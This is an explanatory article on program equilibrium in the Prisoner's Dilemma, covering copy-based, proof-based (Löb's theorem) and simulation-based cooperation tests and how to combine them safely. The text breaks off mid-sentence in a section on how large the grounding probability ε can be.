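# Combining several cooperation tests in one source-reading program: "any test passes" rules and priority orders

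## Programs that read each other's code, and the three tests they use

In a program game, each player submits a computer program that reads the other player's source code and then chooses an action. Economists and computer scientists have studied such games since the 1980s, mostly with the Prisoner's Dilemma as the underlying game, because access to the code makes cooperation possible where ordinary game theory predicts none. The field is also called open-source game theory. The programs that achieve cooperation test the opponent before they act. Some check whether the opponent is a copy of themselves, some look for a proof that it will cooperate, and some run it to see what it does. A program can also use several of these tests, and its behaviour then depends on how it combines them.

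### The game and its equilibria

In *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium* (Filan, 2026), Oesterheld, who works on cooperation between AI systems at Carnegie Mellon University, describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as a choice between defecting, which raises one's own payoff by 1, and cooperating, which raises the other player's by 3. Each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 1 + 3 = 4 and the other player gets 0. The table lists player 1's payoff first.

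| | Player 2 cooperates | Player 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Player 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **Player 1 defects** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever the other player does, defecting earns one point more than cooperating (4 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, 1 instead of 0 if the other defects). So mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of choices from which neither player gains by switching alone. Yet both players would prefer mutual cooperation, which earns them 3 points each instead of 1.

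In the program game, X(Y) is the action that program X chooses when it receives the source code of program Y. If player 1 submits X and player 2 submits Y, they play X(Y) and Y(X), and the table gives their payoffs. A program equilibrium is a pair of programs where neither player could get a higher payoff by submitting a different program while the other player's stays the same. The term comes from *Program Equilibrium* (Tennenholtz, 2004), and the concept is Nash equilibrium with programs as the strategies.

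Two programs that always defect are still in equilibrium, but other equilibria now exist too. Tennenholtz proved that every pair of payoffs the players could get by mixing their actions is the outcome of some program equilibrium, as long as each player gets at least what the other could hold them down to. In this game, that minimum is 1. The payoffs can be quite unequal. If one program always cooperates and the other cooperates 60% of the time, the first averages 1.8 and the second 3.4. The first player still has a reason to stick with this arrangement if the alternative is mutual defection, which gives each player 1.

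A program that runs forever never chooses an action, so the definition needs a rule about halting. Tennenholtz used a small language without loops. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026), in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, admit only sets of programs in which every program halts against every other. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, also allows treating a program that never halts as if it had played some fixed action, such as defect. The choice of rule matters mainly when programs run each other rather than just compare texts.

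The other property people want from such a program is safety. LaVictoire, Fallenstein and colleagues, in *Program Equilibrium in the Prisoner's Dilemma via Löb's Theorem*, call a program X unexploitable if there is no program Y such that X cooperates with Y while Y defects against X. The player who submits X then never gets the payoff of 0. The requirement has to be looser for programs that flip coins. They may cooperate while the other program defects, but only with a stated small probability.

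Being unexploitable is easy, since a program that always defects is unexploitable, but it becomes useful when combined with self-cooperation. Suppose a deterministic, unexploitable program X cooperates with itself. If both players submit X, both get 3. The only higher payoff in the table is 4, which a player can get only by defecting while X cooperates. X never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so neither player can gain by switching programs, and (X, X) is a program equilibrium. Duclaux and colleagues use this argument for the proof-based program below, and it is the main reason safety and stability tend to go together in this literature.

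### Comparing the code

The oldest cooperative program compares its opponent's source code with its own. Oesterheld traces it to Preston McAfee (1984), J. V. Howard (1988), Ariel Rubinstein (1998) and Tennenholtz (2004). He calls it Cooperate with Copies (CwC), and other authors call it CliqueBot.

```
CwC(opponent):
    if opponent's source = CwC's source:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
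```

Two players who both submit CwC get 3 each. If one of them submits anything else, the texts differ, so CwC defects and that player gets at most 1. CwC is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only with itself.

CwC needs its own source code to make the comparison, and it can get it in two ways. The simpler way is for the computer that runs the game to give each program its own text along with the opponent's, and most papers assume something like this. A program can also reproduce its own text without help, as programs called quines do. Instead of containing a full copy of itself, a quine stores a template of its code with a gap in it, and rebuilds the whole text by filling the gap with the template. Kleene's recursion theorem, a standard result about computable functions, guarantees that this is possible in any general-purpose programming language. So a program can refer to itself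 in any of the tests, including in statements such as "the opponent cooperates with *this* program".

The copy test takes little compute and makes no errors in checking whether two programs have identical code, but it checks nothing else. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to the code is enough to make two such programs defect against each other, even though the comment doesn't change what the program does. So is adding a space, or writing "if the programs differ, defect, otherwise cooperate" in place of "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect". LaVictoire and colleagues give a historical example. Howard and McAfee published solutions to the same problem, but Howard wrote his in BASIC and McAfee wrote his as a formula of recursion theory, so the two would have defected against each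 other.

Adding a list of approved partners to CwC would require each player to anticipate the text of every other program worth cooperating with, so it wouldn't help players who write their programs separately. A better test would examine what the opponent does, whatever its code looks like.

### Proving that the opponent cooperates

In one such test, the program DUPOC (short for "Defect Unless Proof Of Cooperation") looks for a proof that the opponent cooperates with it.

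```
DUPOC(opponent):
    if PA proves "opponent(DUPOC) = Cooperate":
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

PA is Peano arithmetic, the standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. Logicians can encode programs and their runs as numbers, so they can use PA to state and prove things about what a program will do. LaVictoire and colleagues call this program FairBot and credit the proof that it cooperates with itself to an unpublished 2012 draft by Vladimir Slepnev.

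DUPOC is unexploitable as long as PA proves only true statements about programs, because it cooperates only if it finds a proof that the opponent cooperates. When DUPOC meets another DUPOC, both cooperate. This result is much harder to see, because each program needs a proof that the other cooperates, and it is natural to guess that both searches fail and both programs defect. Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, asked about 100 graduate students and faculty in computer science what would happen. They had a few minutes for discussion, and around 95% guessed defection.

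The reason is a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. Write □P for the statement "PA proves P", which is itself a statement that PA can express. Löb's theorem is then:

> If PA proves □P → P, then PA proves P.

PA cannot prove in general that everything it proves is true. By Löb's theorem, it can prove "if P is provable, then P" only for statements P that it can prove anyway. The premise is therefore not trivial, even though we expect anything provable to be true.

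The application to DUPOC takes four steps.

1. Let P be the statement "DUPOC cooperates with DUPOC".
2. Suppose that a proof of P exists. Then DUPOC's search finds it, and by the code above DUPOC cooperates, so P holds. This argument uses only the code and can be carried out inside PA. So PA proves □P → P.
3. By Löb's theorem, PA proves P.
4. So a proof of P does exist. Each DUPOC finds it and cooperates.

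Step 2 never assumes that the search will succeed. It only establishes what would happen if it did, and Löb's theorem does the rest.

The theorem's proof avoids the regress by using a sentence Ψ that refers to itself: "if Ψ is provable, then P". Suppose that Ψ is provable. PA can check proofs, so it also proves that Ψ is provable, and these two facts together give a proof of P. By the theorem's premise, if P is provable, then P is true. So if Ψ is provable, then P holds. This conditional is Ψ itself, so the argument has proved Ψ. Ψ is therefore provable, and P follows.

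The two programs do not need to share their code. LaVictoire and colleagues redo the argument for two separate implementations. Let A₁ be "the first program cooperates with the second" and A₂ "the second cooperates with the first". From the two source codes, PA proves □A₂ → A₁ and □A₁ → A₂. A proof of "A₁ and A₂" contains a proof of each half, so PA also proves □(A₁ and A₂) → (A₁ and A₂), and Löb's theorem delivers both. Spaces, comments and even the programming language make no difference here, which is the whole advantage over CwC. (Nothing in the argument depends on cooperation being the good outcome, either: the mirror-image program CUPOD, which cooperates unless it finds a proof of defection, ends up defecting against itself.)

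DUPOC as written above is not really a program. No algorithm can decide in general whether PA proves a given statement, so a search that finds no proof would go on forever. Critch fixed this by limiting the search to proofs of at most k characters. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let p(k) be a statement that depends on k. Roughly, Critch's bounded version of Löb's theorem is that if the proof system proves that □ₖp(k) → p(k) for every k, then it proves p(k) for every k above some threshold. Let p(k) be "DUPOC with limit k cooperates with its copy". The premise follows from the code as in step 2, so two copies cooperate once k is large enough. Critch also extends the result to programs with different code and different limits, if each cooperates whenever it finds a suitable proof and the limits are large enough to allow for the length of the opponent's code.

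The limit introduces a new failure in which DUPOC defects against a cooperative opponent because the shortest proof that the opponent cooperates is longer than k. If k is very small, this happens even against a program that ignores its input and always cooperates.

Critch and colleagues have their programs search for a proof by going through all possible strings in alphabetical order, which takes time exponential in the length of the proof. With an alphabet of 50 symbols, there are about 10¹⁷⁰ strings of 100 characters. They answer that the theorem does not depend on the order of the search, so a program could try the known proof of mutual cooperation first and finish in a fraction of a second. That seems right for opponents whose proof somebody has anticipated, but it helps less with unfamiliar opponents. It is also unclear how large k has to be. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, lists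 an explicit threshold for two copies as an open problem. The search may fail for some opponents at any practical k. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, note that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network.

### Running the opponent

A program that can read its opponent's code can also run it. The simplest version runs the opponent with the program's own source as input and copies the action it returns. This works when only one player does it. If one player submits such a program first and the other responds, the second player's best reply is a program that cooperates. But if both players submit it, each program runs the other in an endless loop. No Löb-like theorem resolves this loop, because a simulation has to finish before it returns anything.

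Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solved the problem with randomness. The ε-grounded FairBot (εGFB) cooperates outright with a small probability ε and otherwise runs the opponent's program.

```
εGFB(opponent):
    with probability ε:
        return Cooperate
    return opponent(εGFB)
```

When two copies meet, each level of the simulation has a chance ε of stopping, so the chain ends with probability 1. The level that stops returns "cooperate", and every level above it returns the same answer, so the two copies always cooperate. Oesterheld compares this to tit for tat, the strategy for repeated games that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move. Stopping with chance ε corresponds to the first round, and the simulation corresponds to the previous round.

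εGFB cooperates with probability ε even against a program that always defects, so it is unexploitable only in the looser sense. Two copies still form a program equilibrium if ε is positive and no more than 2/3, so in theory ε does not need to be very small.

Simulation also takes time. The chain runs through an average of (1 − ε)/ε simulations before it stops, which is 99 for ε = 0.01. Lowering ε makes the program safer but slower. Filan found this wasteful because the repeated simulations produce no new information. Proving mutual cooperation takes the same amount of work whatever ε is, but simulation also works on code too complicated to prove anything about, provided that the code halts.

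### Putting the tests into one program

These strengths and weaknesses are a reason to use more than one test. In conversation with Oesterheld, Filan suggested using a proof if there is one and simulating otherwise. Filan then sketched a version of εGFB that first checks whether the opponent is a copy, then whether it is the ordinary εGFB, and simulates only after that. Filan added that this version could include some proof search too. Oesterheld preferred to keep εGFB as it is and speed up its execution. A clever compiler could detect that two such programs are about to call each other, draw the depth of the chain at random from the right distribution, and skip the calls. This would save time against familiar opponents, but the program would still have only one rule for deciding whether to cooperate.

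The combined program, called A from here on, takes the other route and puts all three tests in a row.

```
A(opponent):
    if opponent's source = A's source:                  # copy test
        return Cooperate
    if a proof of at most k characters shows that
       opponent(A) = Cooperate:                         # proof test
        return Cooperate
    if running opponent(A) returns Cooperate:           # simulation test
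        return Cooperate
    return Defect                                       # default action
```

An exact copy passes immediately, after one text comparison. If the opponent's code is different, A tries the proof test, and if the proof search fails, A runs the opponent. A takes the default action only if the opponent fails all three tests. Each test concerns the opponent's behaviour towards A as a whole, not towards CwC or DUPOC, and the safety of the combined program depends on this. The simulation test used here is the plain version, which can loop like the simplest simulator above if the opponent also runs A. To stop reliably, it needs something like the ε step of εGFB.

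The theorems about the single-test programs do not automatically apply to A. DUPOC cooperates only after finding a proof, but A may cooperate if any of its three tests passes. An opponent that reads A's code can respond to the extra tests, so some opponents that cooperate with DUPOC might not cooperate with A, and adding a test might lose partners as well as gain them.

An analysis of A needs to establish whether an opponent that defects can pass one of the three tests, whether two players who submit A still have no reason to switch, and how large the combined chance of error is if each test has some small chance of error. The order of the tests might affect only the running time, since every pass leads to the same action. But the order would also affect A's action if one of the tests could make A defect without running the remaining ones.

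## When cooperating if any test passes is safe and stable

The argument Critch and colleagues give for DUPOC's safety relies on just one fact, that its proof search succeeds only if the opponent cooperates. A program using any other test with this property would also be safe, as would one using several such tests joined by "or". Nobody seems to have published the result for several tests, but it follows from the same argument with small changes.

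### The result for several tests

Call a test sound for A if it passes only against opponents that cooperate with A. In symbols, whenever the test passes on a program Y, Y(A) = Cooperate. Suppose that A is deterministic, that its tests always finish, and that it cooperates if at least one of them passes and defects otherwise. Then:

If every test is sound for A, then A is safe, meaning that it is unexploitable. If, in addition, at least one test passes when A meets itself, then A is also stable, meaning that (A, A) is a program equilibrium in which each player gets 3.

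To prove safety, suppose A cooperates with some program Y. Then at least one test passed. That test is sound for A, so Y cooperates with A. The proof doesn't depend on which test passed or what the other tests would have returned.

Stability follows from safety, as it does for DUPOC. A cooperates with itself because one of its tests passes, and no program can get more than 3 against A, because that would require defecting while A cooperates, which safety rules out. The same argument works for any Prisoner's Dilemma payoffs, since only a player who defects against a cooperator gets more than the payoff for mutual cooperation.

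A's safety protects the player who submits it from getting 0, but the stability proof relies on it to remove the *other* player's reason to switch. The two players therefore don't need to submit the same program. Suppose player 1 submits X and player 2 submits Z, where both programs are deterministic and unexploitable and cooperate with each other. Player 1 cannot get more than 3 against Z, because Z never cooperates with a defector, and player 2 cannot get more than 3 against X for the same reason. So (X, Z) is also an equilibrium.

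Oesterheld uses essentially this argument to show that DUPOC, εGFB and two other proof-based programs form equilibria in every pairing. No reply to any of these programs does better than mutual cooperation, though εGFB needs a separate calculation because it randomises. Both programs need to be safe, however. If player 1 submits a program that always cooperates and player 2 submits DUPOC, they cooperate, but player 2 could get 4 by switching to a program that always defects.

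### Checking the three tests

The copy test passes only if the opponent's text is identical to A's. Such an opponent runs the same test on A, gets the same result and cooperates. The test is sound for A because A's own code includes the rule to cooperate when the test passes, so any copy of A follows that rule too. This requires no assumptions about logic or about what anyone can prove.

The copy test also ensures that A cooperates with its copies, which stability requires. DUPOC cooperates with its copy only if the limit k is large enough. With k = 10, for example, no proof would fit, and two copies would defect against each other. A cooperates with its copies whatever the limit, so (A, A) is an equilibrium for every k. Two players who both submit A therefore don't need to know how large k must be for DUPOC to cooperate with its copy, which Levine lists as an open problem.

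The proof test is sound for A if the proof system proves only truths. Duclaux and colleagues derive this from the standard fact that the axioms of Peano arithmetic are true of the whole numbers and the rules of logic lead from true statements only to true ones. The limit k does not reduce safety, since a smaller limit makes the test pass less often but never makes it pass wrongly.

If Peano arithmetic were inconsistent, it would prove every statement, so the proof-based programs would cooperate with everyone, as Oesterheld points out. If the opponent is deterministic and halts, consistency is enough for the test to be safe. Suppose that Y defects against A. Y's run has finitely many steps, and Peano arithmetic can verify each of them, so it proves that Y defects. If it also proved that Y cooperates, it would be inconsistent. In practice, a bug in the proof-checking code seems more likely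 than an inconsistency in Peano arithmetic.

The simulation test is sound for A if the opponent is deterministic and its simulated run finishes, because the same program with the same input returns the same action in the test as in the game. Duclaux and colleagues describe a successful simulation as a concrete computational proof of what the simulated program does. On this view, the proof test and the simulation test establish the same fact by different methods.

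This only works if the test run reproduces the conditions of the game. The opponent must receive A's complete source code and must not have anything else, such as a clock, that would let it tell the test from the game. If A stops a run because it takes too long, A must count the test as failed. A randomised opponent may cooperate in the test run and defect in the game, so the guarantee then becomes a bound on a probability.

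Critch and colleagues also study a fourth test, which looks unsound at first. Their program CIMCIC ("Cooperate If My Cooperation Implies Cooperation") searches for a proof of the statement "if I cooperate, the opponent cooperates". In logic, an if-then statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. So when CIMCIC defects against a program that always defects, the statement is true even though the opponent doesn't cooperate.

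CIMCIC is still unexploitable. It cooperates when it finds a proof that its cooperation implies the opponent's. Because the proof system is sound, that implication is true, and the opponent therefore cooperates too. A could use the same test, with the statement "if A cooperates with the opponent, the opponent cooperates with A". So whether a test is sound for A can depend on what A does when the test passes, as well as on the statement it checks.

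### Testing a component instead of the whole program

An obvious way to build a combined program is to take the published programs and call them as subroutines:

```
B(opponent):
    if CwC(opponent) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    if DUPOC(opponent) = Cooperate:
        return Cooperate
    return Defect
```

CwC and DUPOC are both unexploitable, but B is not. The test inside each is sound for that program but not for B, and an opponent can exploit B through either test.

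When B meets CwC, B's call to CwC(opponent) finds that the opponent's text matches CwC's, so B cooperates. CwC compares B's text with its own, finds a difference and defects. The player who submitted B gets 0 and the other gets 4. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) consider extending the copy test to a list of approved source codes, and briefly warn that the list should contain only programs that would cooperate with the program that holds it. CwC does not meet this condition with B, because it cooperates only with CwC.

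Other entries in such a list can be sound. If A's list contains the text of DUPOC, then A cooperates with DUPOC, and this is easy to prove because the proof only has to show that two texts match. If DUPOC's limit is large enough for this proof, DUPOC finds it and cooperates with A. In that case, listing DUPOC is what makes the entry sound, much as with the copy test. Listing CwC cannot have this effect, because CwC ignores everything about its opponent except the text.

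The call to DUPOC in B's code fails for a similar reason. DUPOC(opponent) returns "cooperate" if there is a short proof that the opponent cooperates with *DUPOC*, and an opponent may treat DUPOC and B differently. The simplest example is a program that cooperates with DUPOC's exact source code and with nothing else:

```
OnlyDUPOC(opponent):
    if opponent's source = DUPOC's source:
        return Cooperate
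    return Defect
```

It is easy to prove that OnlyDUPOC cooperates with DUPOC, so B cooperates with OnlyDUPOC. But B's source code differs from DUPOC's, so OnlyDUPOC defects against B. B again gets 0 and its opponent gets 4.

This example adapts one from Barasz and colleagues. Their program JustBot cooperates if it can prove that the opponent cooperates with FairBot (their name for DUPOC). A program that cooperates only with that FairBot exploits JustBot. The mistake is easy to overlook in code. In a Lisp-style version posted in the forum thread *is there only one fairbot*, both programs look for a proof about the opponent's action. The only difference, which another commenter took for a typo, is that FairBot passes its own source code to the opponent, while JustBot passes FairBot's.

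Barasz and colleagues also show that no modal agent can exploit JustBot. Modal agents are a large class of programs whose actions depend only on what they can prove about their opponent's behaviour. JustBot and FairBot take the same action against every opponent, so a modal agent cannot treat them differently. Only a program that looks at the text, such as OnlyDUPOC, can tell them apart.

I would not rely on this protection for a combined program. For one thing, OnlyDUPOC is only a few lines long, and anyone who has read B's code could write it. For another, the protection depends on the stand-in behaving exactly like the program that uses it. Duclaux and colleagues have a program in their library called TitForTatBot, which runs the opponent against a program that always cooperates and copies the result. Another program in the library, OBot, cooperates only with opponents that cooperate both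 with that program and with one that always defects. OBot therefore cooperates with the unconditional cooperator, and TitForTatBot, seeing this in its test run, cooperates with OBot. But TitForTatBot defects against a program that always defects, so OBot defects against TitForTatBot. OBot gets the highest payoff without comparing any texts. (EBot, which combines several tests of this kind, has the same weakness.)

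Playing B against itself would not reveal the problem. B cooperates with DUPOC because DUPOC cooperates with itself, and for large k DUPOC can find a proof that B cooperates with it. DUPOC(B) therefore returns "cooperate", so B cooperates with itself. Two players who submit B would get 3 each, as would two players who submit A. But (B, B) is not an equilibrium, since either player could switch to CwC and get 4.

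Correcting the code means making each test refer to the complete program that contains it, as the tests in A do. Unlike B, A compares the opponent's source code with its own instead of CwC's, looks for a proof about opponent(A) instead of opponent(DUPOC), and runs opponent(A) instead of opponent(εGFB) in its simulation test. In all three tests, "A" stands for the entire text, including the default action, so if a programmer changes one line, every test has to refer to the new text. This happens automatically if A receives its own source code when it runs, or reconstructs it as a quine does, but not if somebody pastes an older version into the tests.

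### Why one unsound test is enough to make the program unsafe

Suppose that A cooperates if any of its tests passes, and that one test passes against a program Y that defects against A. Then A cooperates with Y whatever the other tests return, and Y exploits it. So every test has to be sound. Adding more sound tests can't prevent this, because they can only give A more reasons to cooperate. If A still cooperates with itself, the unsound test also means that both players using A is no longer an equilibrium, because either could switch to Y and get 4 instead of 3.

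The default action needs the same care. A program that cooperates by default behaves as if it had one more test at the end that always passes. CUPOD, for example, cooperates unless it finds a proof that the opponent defects. Critch and colleagues consider CUPOD with a proof limit of 10 characters against a program that always defects. No proof that the opponent defects fits into 10 characters, so CUPOD cooperates and gets 0. With a limit of a billion characters, CUPOD finds the proof and defects.

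A larger limit doesn't make CUPOD safe in general, though. Critch and colleagues conjectured that DUPOC exploits CUPOD when both have the same large limit. The two programs look like mirror images, with "cooperate" and "defect" swapped, which suggests that they should take opposite actions when they meet. The researchers could not prove the conjecture because swapping the words in the programs doesn't swap them inside the proof checker.

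Duclaux and colleagues settled the question for a proof system that treats the two actions symmetrically. In their system, swapping the actions throughout a proof gives another valid proof of the same length. Swapping the actions in both programs turns DUPOC into CUPOD and CUPOD into DUPOC, so the two must take opposite actions when they play each other. DUPOC never cooperates with a defector, so DUPOC must defect while CUPOD cooperates. This holds for every shared limit k.

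### Why a veto does not make a safe program exploitable

A veto makes the program defect regardless of the results of the tests after it. Suppose that a programmer adds a veto to A and that the cooperation tests are sound for the new program. The new program still cooperates only if one of these tests passes, so it is still unexploitable. This holds even if the veto is badly designed or makes the program defect at random, because a veto can only replace cooperation with defection.

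By the same reasoning, a program that cooperates only if *all* its tests pass needs just one sound test to be safe, and its other tests can check anything. For example, PrudentBot, from Barasz and colleagues, cooperates only if it can prove both that the opponent cooperates with PrudentBot and that the opponent defects against a program that always defects. The second requirement is there so that PrudentBot defects against programs that cooperate with everyone. This test would be unsafe on its own, because it checks how the opponent treats a different program. It is harmless as an additional requirement, because the first proof is enough to make PrudentBot unexploitable.

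The forum post *yet more modal combat* describes a program with a stranger veto. It uses a weak proof system and a strong one. If the weak system proves that the opponent cooperates, the program *defects*. Otherwise it cooperates if the strong system proves that the opponent cooperates, and defects if not. The program therefore exploits opponents whose cooperation is easy to prove, but it never gets the payoff of 0, because it cooperates only after the strong system has proved that the opponent cooperates.

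There is one way to get a veto wrong, and it is again the error of testing a component. Instead of adding a line to DUPOC, a programmer might wrap DUPOC in a new program:

```
Guarded(opponent):
    if veto(opponent):
        return Defect
    return DUPOC(opponent)
```

Guarded can be exploited, even though DUPOC cannot be and the veto only removes cooperation, because DUPOC(opponent) checks how the opponent treats DUPOC, not how it treats Guarded. OnlyDUPOC exploits Guarded just as it exploits B, unless the veto catches it. So a veto preserves safety only if the remaining tests refer to the new program, as PrudentBot's do. Stability is a separate matter, because a veto that applies to the program's own source code leaves it safe but reduces its payoff from meeting a copy from 3 to 1.

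Programs could also combine proof tests in more complicated ways using "and", "or" and "not". A comment in *is there only one fairbot* shows what this can achieve for idealised programs with no limit on proof length. Let Q be the statement that the opponent cooperates with a given program. That program's choice may depend on three facts: whether Peano arithmetic proves Q, whether it disproves Q, and whether it proves a contradiction.

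If Peano arithmetic proves only truths, it either proves Q, proves that Q is false, or proves neither. An unexploitable program has to defect when Q is provably false. It also has to defect when neither is provable, because the opponent may be defecting in a way that Peano arithmetic cannot prove. It can therefore cooperate only when Q is provable, so it either behaves like DUPOC or always defects.

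The comment lists one variant that cooperates only if Q is provable and Peano arithmetic is consistent. Unlike DUPOC, this variant defects against itself, even though the added condition is true. To cooperate with its copy, it would need a proof that the copy cooperates, which would include a proof that Peano arithmetic is consistent. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, Peano arithmetic cannot prove its own consistency. DUPOC is the only program on the list that is both unexploitable and able to cooperate with itself.

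More programs qualify once they can search for proofs about provability. The comment's example cooperates if Peano arithmetic proves that Q is provable. It is unexploitable and cooperates with itself, but PrudentBot, which cooperates with DUPOC, defects against it.

In the idealised setting, the copy test and the simulation test would add nothing to DUPOC, at least against deterministic opponents that halt. Whenever one of them passes, a finite computation shows that the opponent cooperates, and a proof in Peano arithmetic can follow that computation step by step to the same conclusion. The tests can change A's action only because A's proof search has a limit, k, and the proof that follows a long computation may be longer than that.

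## Simulation inside the combination, and how the risk of error adds up

The simulation test is useful when the proof that an opponent cooperates is longer than k characters, but it is the only one of the three tests that can run forever. It stops only when the opponent's program stops, and that program may run A.

### Why two simulators loop

The plain simulator (Sim) loops forever against its copy, because each level of simulation needs the answer from the level below and there is no lowest level.

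The loop occurs only when two programs run each other and neither can stop without running the other. If the opponent never runs A, simulating the opponent is an ordinary computation that ends when the opponent's program does. The loop also ends if just one of the two programs can stop without simulating the other. Oesterheld allows the two players to use different values of ε, and one can be 0, which makes that player's program Sim. Only every second level can then stop the chain, so with ε = 0.01 Sim needs an average of 199 simulations, compared with 99 when both programs can stop. But A's programmer cannot count on the opponent to end the loop.

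### Stopping after a fixed time

To stop the simulation from running forever, A can run the opponent for at most T steps and treat an unfinished run as a failed test, which keeps the test sound.

The limit doesn't help Sim cooperate with its copy, however large T is. Suppose the simulated run finishes in t steps, with t no greater than T. The outer run has to carry out those t steps and then at least one more to return its own action, so it takes more than t steps. But both runs are the same program with the same input, so they must take the same number of steps. This is a contradiction, so the simulated run never finishes in time, and both copies defect. *osgt is weird*, a blog post about open-source game theory, points to the same regress for DUPOC, which cannot write down a complete simulation of itself with a finite limit k. DUPOC gets around this by using Löb's theorem, which is not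 an option for a simulator.

Different limits don't help either. If one simulator allows 1,000 steps and the other a million, the first runs out of time and defects. The second runs long enough to reach that result, so it defects too. Simulators programmed to cooperate when time runs out would cooperate with each other, but an opponent could waste T steps and then defect, and it would get 4.

Time limits can also prevent cooperation with a grounded program. *A failed solution to open-source game theory*, a forum post about ways to avoid nested simulations, describes BudgetBot, which runs its opponent for one second and defects if it has no answer by then. The post notes that BudgetBot can time out against εGFB. How often this happens depends on how many levels of simulation fit into one second. If there is time for 50 chances to stop and ε = 0.01, the chain ends in time with probability 1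 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 40%. Raising this to 99% takes 459 chances, or 44 if ε = 0.1. With a limit in seconds, the same program may also finish on one run and time out on the next, so A should count steps instead.

The post's main idea is to break the simulation loop instead of putting a time limit on it. Its NiceProbeInspector replaces every call to NiceProbeInspector in the opponent's code with the answer "cooperate", then checks whether the edited program can still defect. εGFB passes because both of its branches now return "cooperate". But two NiceProbeInspectors defect against each other, because neither contains a call for the edit to replace. BudgetBot also passes, but if it runs out of time in the real game, it defects while NiceProbeInspector cooperates. The test is therefore unsound, even though BudgetBot isn't designed to exploit anyone.

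A commenter on the post suggests giving each program a budget of computing steps, called "gas", part of which it can pass on to the programs it simulates. Suppose each simulator passes on half of its budget and cooperates when it has too little left to run anything. Two copies then cooperate, because the lowest level cooperates and each level above copies the one below. But a program may be able to read its own budget, and an opponent could then exploit the simulator by defecting when it has the full budget and cooperating otherwise. The simulated opponent has half the budget and cooperates, so the simulator cooperates too. In the actual game, the opponent has the full budget and defects.

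### Stopping at random

The ε step of εGFB avoids this problem by making the depth of the chain random. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* compares the simulated programs to players in a repeated game that has a fixed chance of ending after each round. A simulated program cannot determine how many levels are above it, just as those players never know whether they are in the last round.

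The drawback is that A now cooperates with a defector with probability ε. A defector's average payoff against εGFB is the same as its payoff per round against tit for tat in a repeated game. With ε = 0.01, the repeated game lasts 100 rounds on average. A player who always defects against tit for tat gets 4 in the first round and 1 in each of the others, for a total of 103, or 1.03 per round. Against εGFB, a program that always defects gets 4 with probability 0.01 and 1 otherwise, which also averages 1.03. Oesterheld proved that in other two-player games too, any strategy that reacts only to the opponent's last move can be turned into a program that inherits its properties. Oesterheld explained to Filan that the program is exactly as exploitable as the strategy.

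### What the copy and proof tests already cover

A time limit fails when a simulator meets itself, but A doesn't need its simulation test in that case, because an exact copy passes the copy test.

Suppose instead that two players write their own versions, A₁ and A₂, with different text. The copy test fails, so both go on to the proof test. The Löb argument for two separate versions of DUPOC applies to them too, because it doesn't depend on what a program does after a failed proof search. So if the proof limits are large enough, A₁ and A₂ also cooperate without running each other.

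A can therefore often use the time-limited simulation and avoid the ε step. It then never cooperates with a deterministic defector, and two players who submit A still get 3 each. The order of the tests matters because an unlimited simulation placed first could start the loop before A reached the others.

The time-limited version fails to cooperate with one kind of program, which runs A, copies its action, and is too complicated for A to prove anything about. When A simulates such a program, the program calls A again from the beginning. The new run of A compares the texts, goes through the whole proof search without success, and starts another simulation. The outermost time limit eventually runs out, and A defects.

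Grounding would let A cooperate with this opponent, but at ε = 0.01 A would repeat the failed proof search about 100 times. The search is the same each time, so the computer running the game could store the result and reuse it (memoization). Whether grounding is worthwhile then depends on how likely opponents like this one are, compared with defectors that would benefit from the ε step.

### Running the opponent more than once

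A programmer might want A to simulate the opponent twice, for instance because the opponent randomises. This can bring the endless loop back even with the ε step in place. Let h be the probability that a grounded program halts when each level needs two simulations. It halts if it stops immediately, which has probability ε, or if it continues and both simulations halt:

> h = ε + (1 − ε)h²

The solutions are 1 and ε/(1 − ε). *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* shows that for ε below 1/2, h cannot exceed the smaller one, ε/(1 − ε). With ε = 0.01 this is 1/99, so the programs have about a 99% chance of never halting. More generally, if each level starts more than one simulation on average, the process has a positive chance of never ending.

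The number of simulations depends on how A combines the two results. If A cooperates when *either* run returns "cooperate", it can skip the second run when the first returns "cooperate". Two grounded programs of this kind always get "cooperate" from the first run, so they never start the second and the chain ends as usual. If A requires *both* runs to return "cooperate", it always has to do the second run, and the simulations multiply.

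The paper's solution is to choose the depth before simulating anything. Each program receives a sequence of random numbers and counts how many come before the first number below ε. If the count is 0, it acts at once. Otherwise it runs the other programs on the same sequence with one or more numbers removed from the front. Every simulated program of this kind therefore gets a smaller count, so the nesting cannot go deeper than the original count. These programs provably halt against each other with probability 1, for any number of players. Without memoization, the expected running time is infinite for small ε because the number of simulations grows too fast from level to level. Most of these simulations are duplicates, so memoization makes the expected time finite and polynomial in 1/ε.

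The method also widens the range of possible equilibria. If all programs can read the same random sequence, they can achieve any payoffs the players could reach by coordinating their actions, as long as each player gets strictly more than the others could hold them down to. This is not true for every game when each program has its own random numbers.

The paper's counterexample has three pirates who get 10 gold pieces each if they all cooperate. A pirate who defects can get 14, and the other two have punishments that work only if they act together. A program can defect with probability 3/4 in such a way that simulations of it show defection only 3/4 of the time, independently of whether it defects in the game. The punishment then often fails, and the defecting pirate gets more than 10.6 gold pieces on average. The paper shows that no program that works purely by simulation can sustain full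 cooperation in this game without shared randomness.

The Prisoner's Dilemma used here does not have this problem. Each player's payoff is a sum of two parts, one for each player's action, so only the probabilities of the actions matter, not whether the actions coincide. For games of this kind, the paper proves that separate random numbers are enough.

### How large ε can be

The same property makes it easy to work out how much leakage A can afford. Suppose that the opponent cooperates with A with probability q, and A cooperates with the opponent with probability r. The opponent gains 1 whenever it defects and 3 whenever A cooperates, so its expected payoff is

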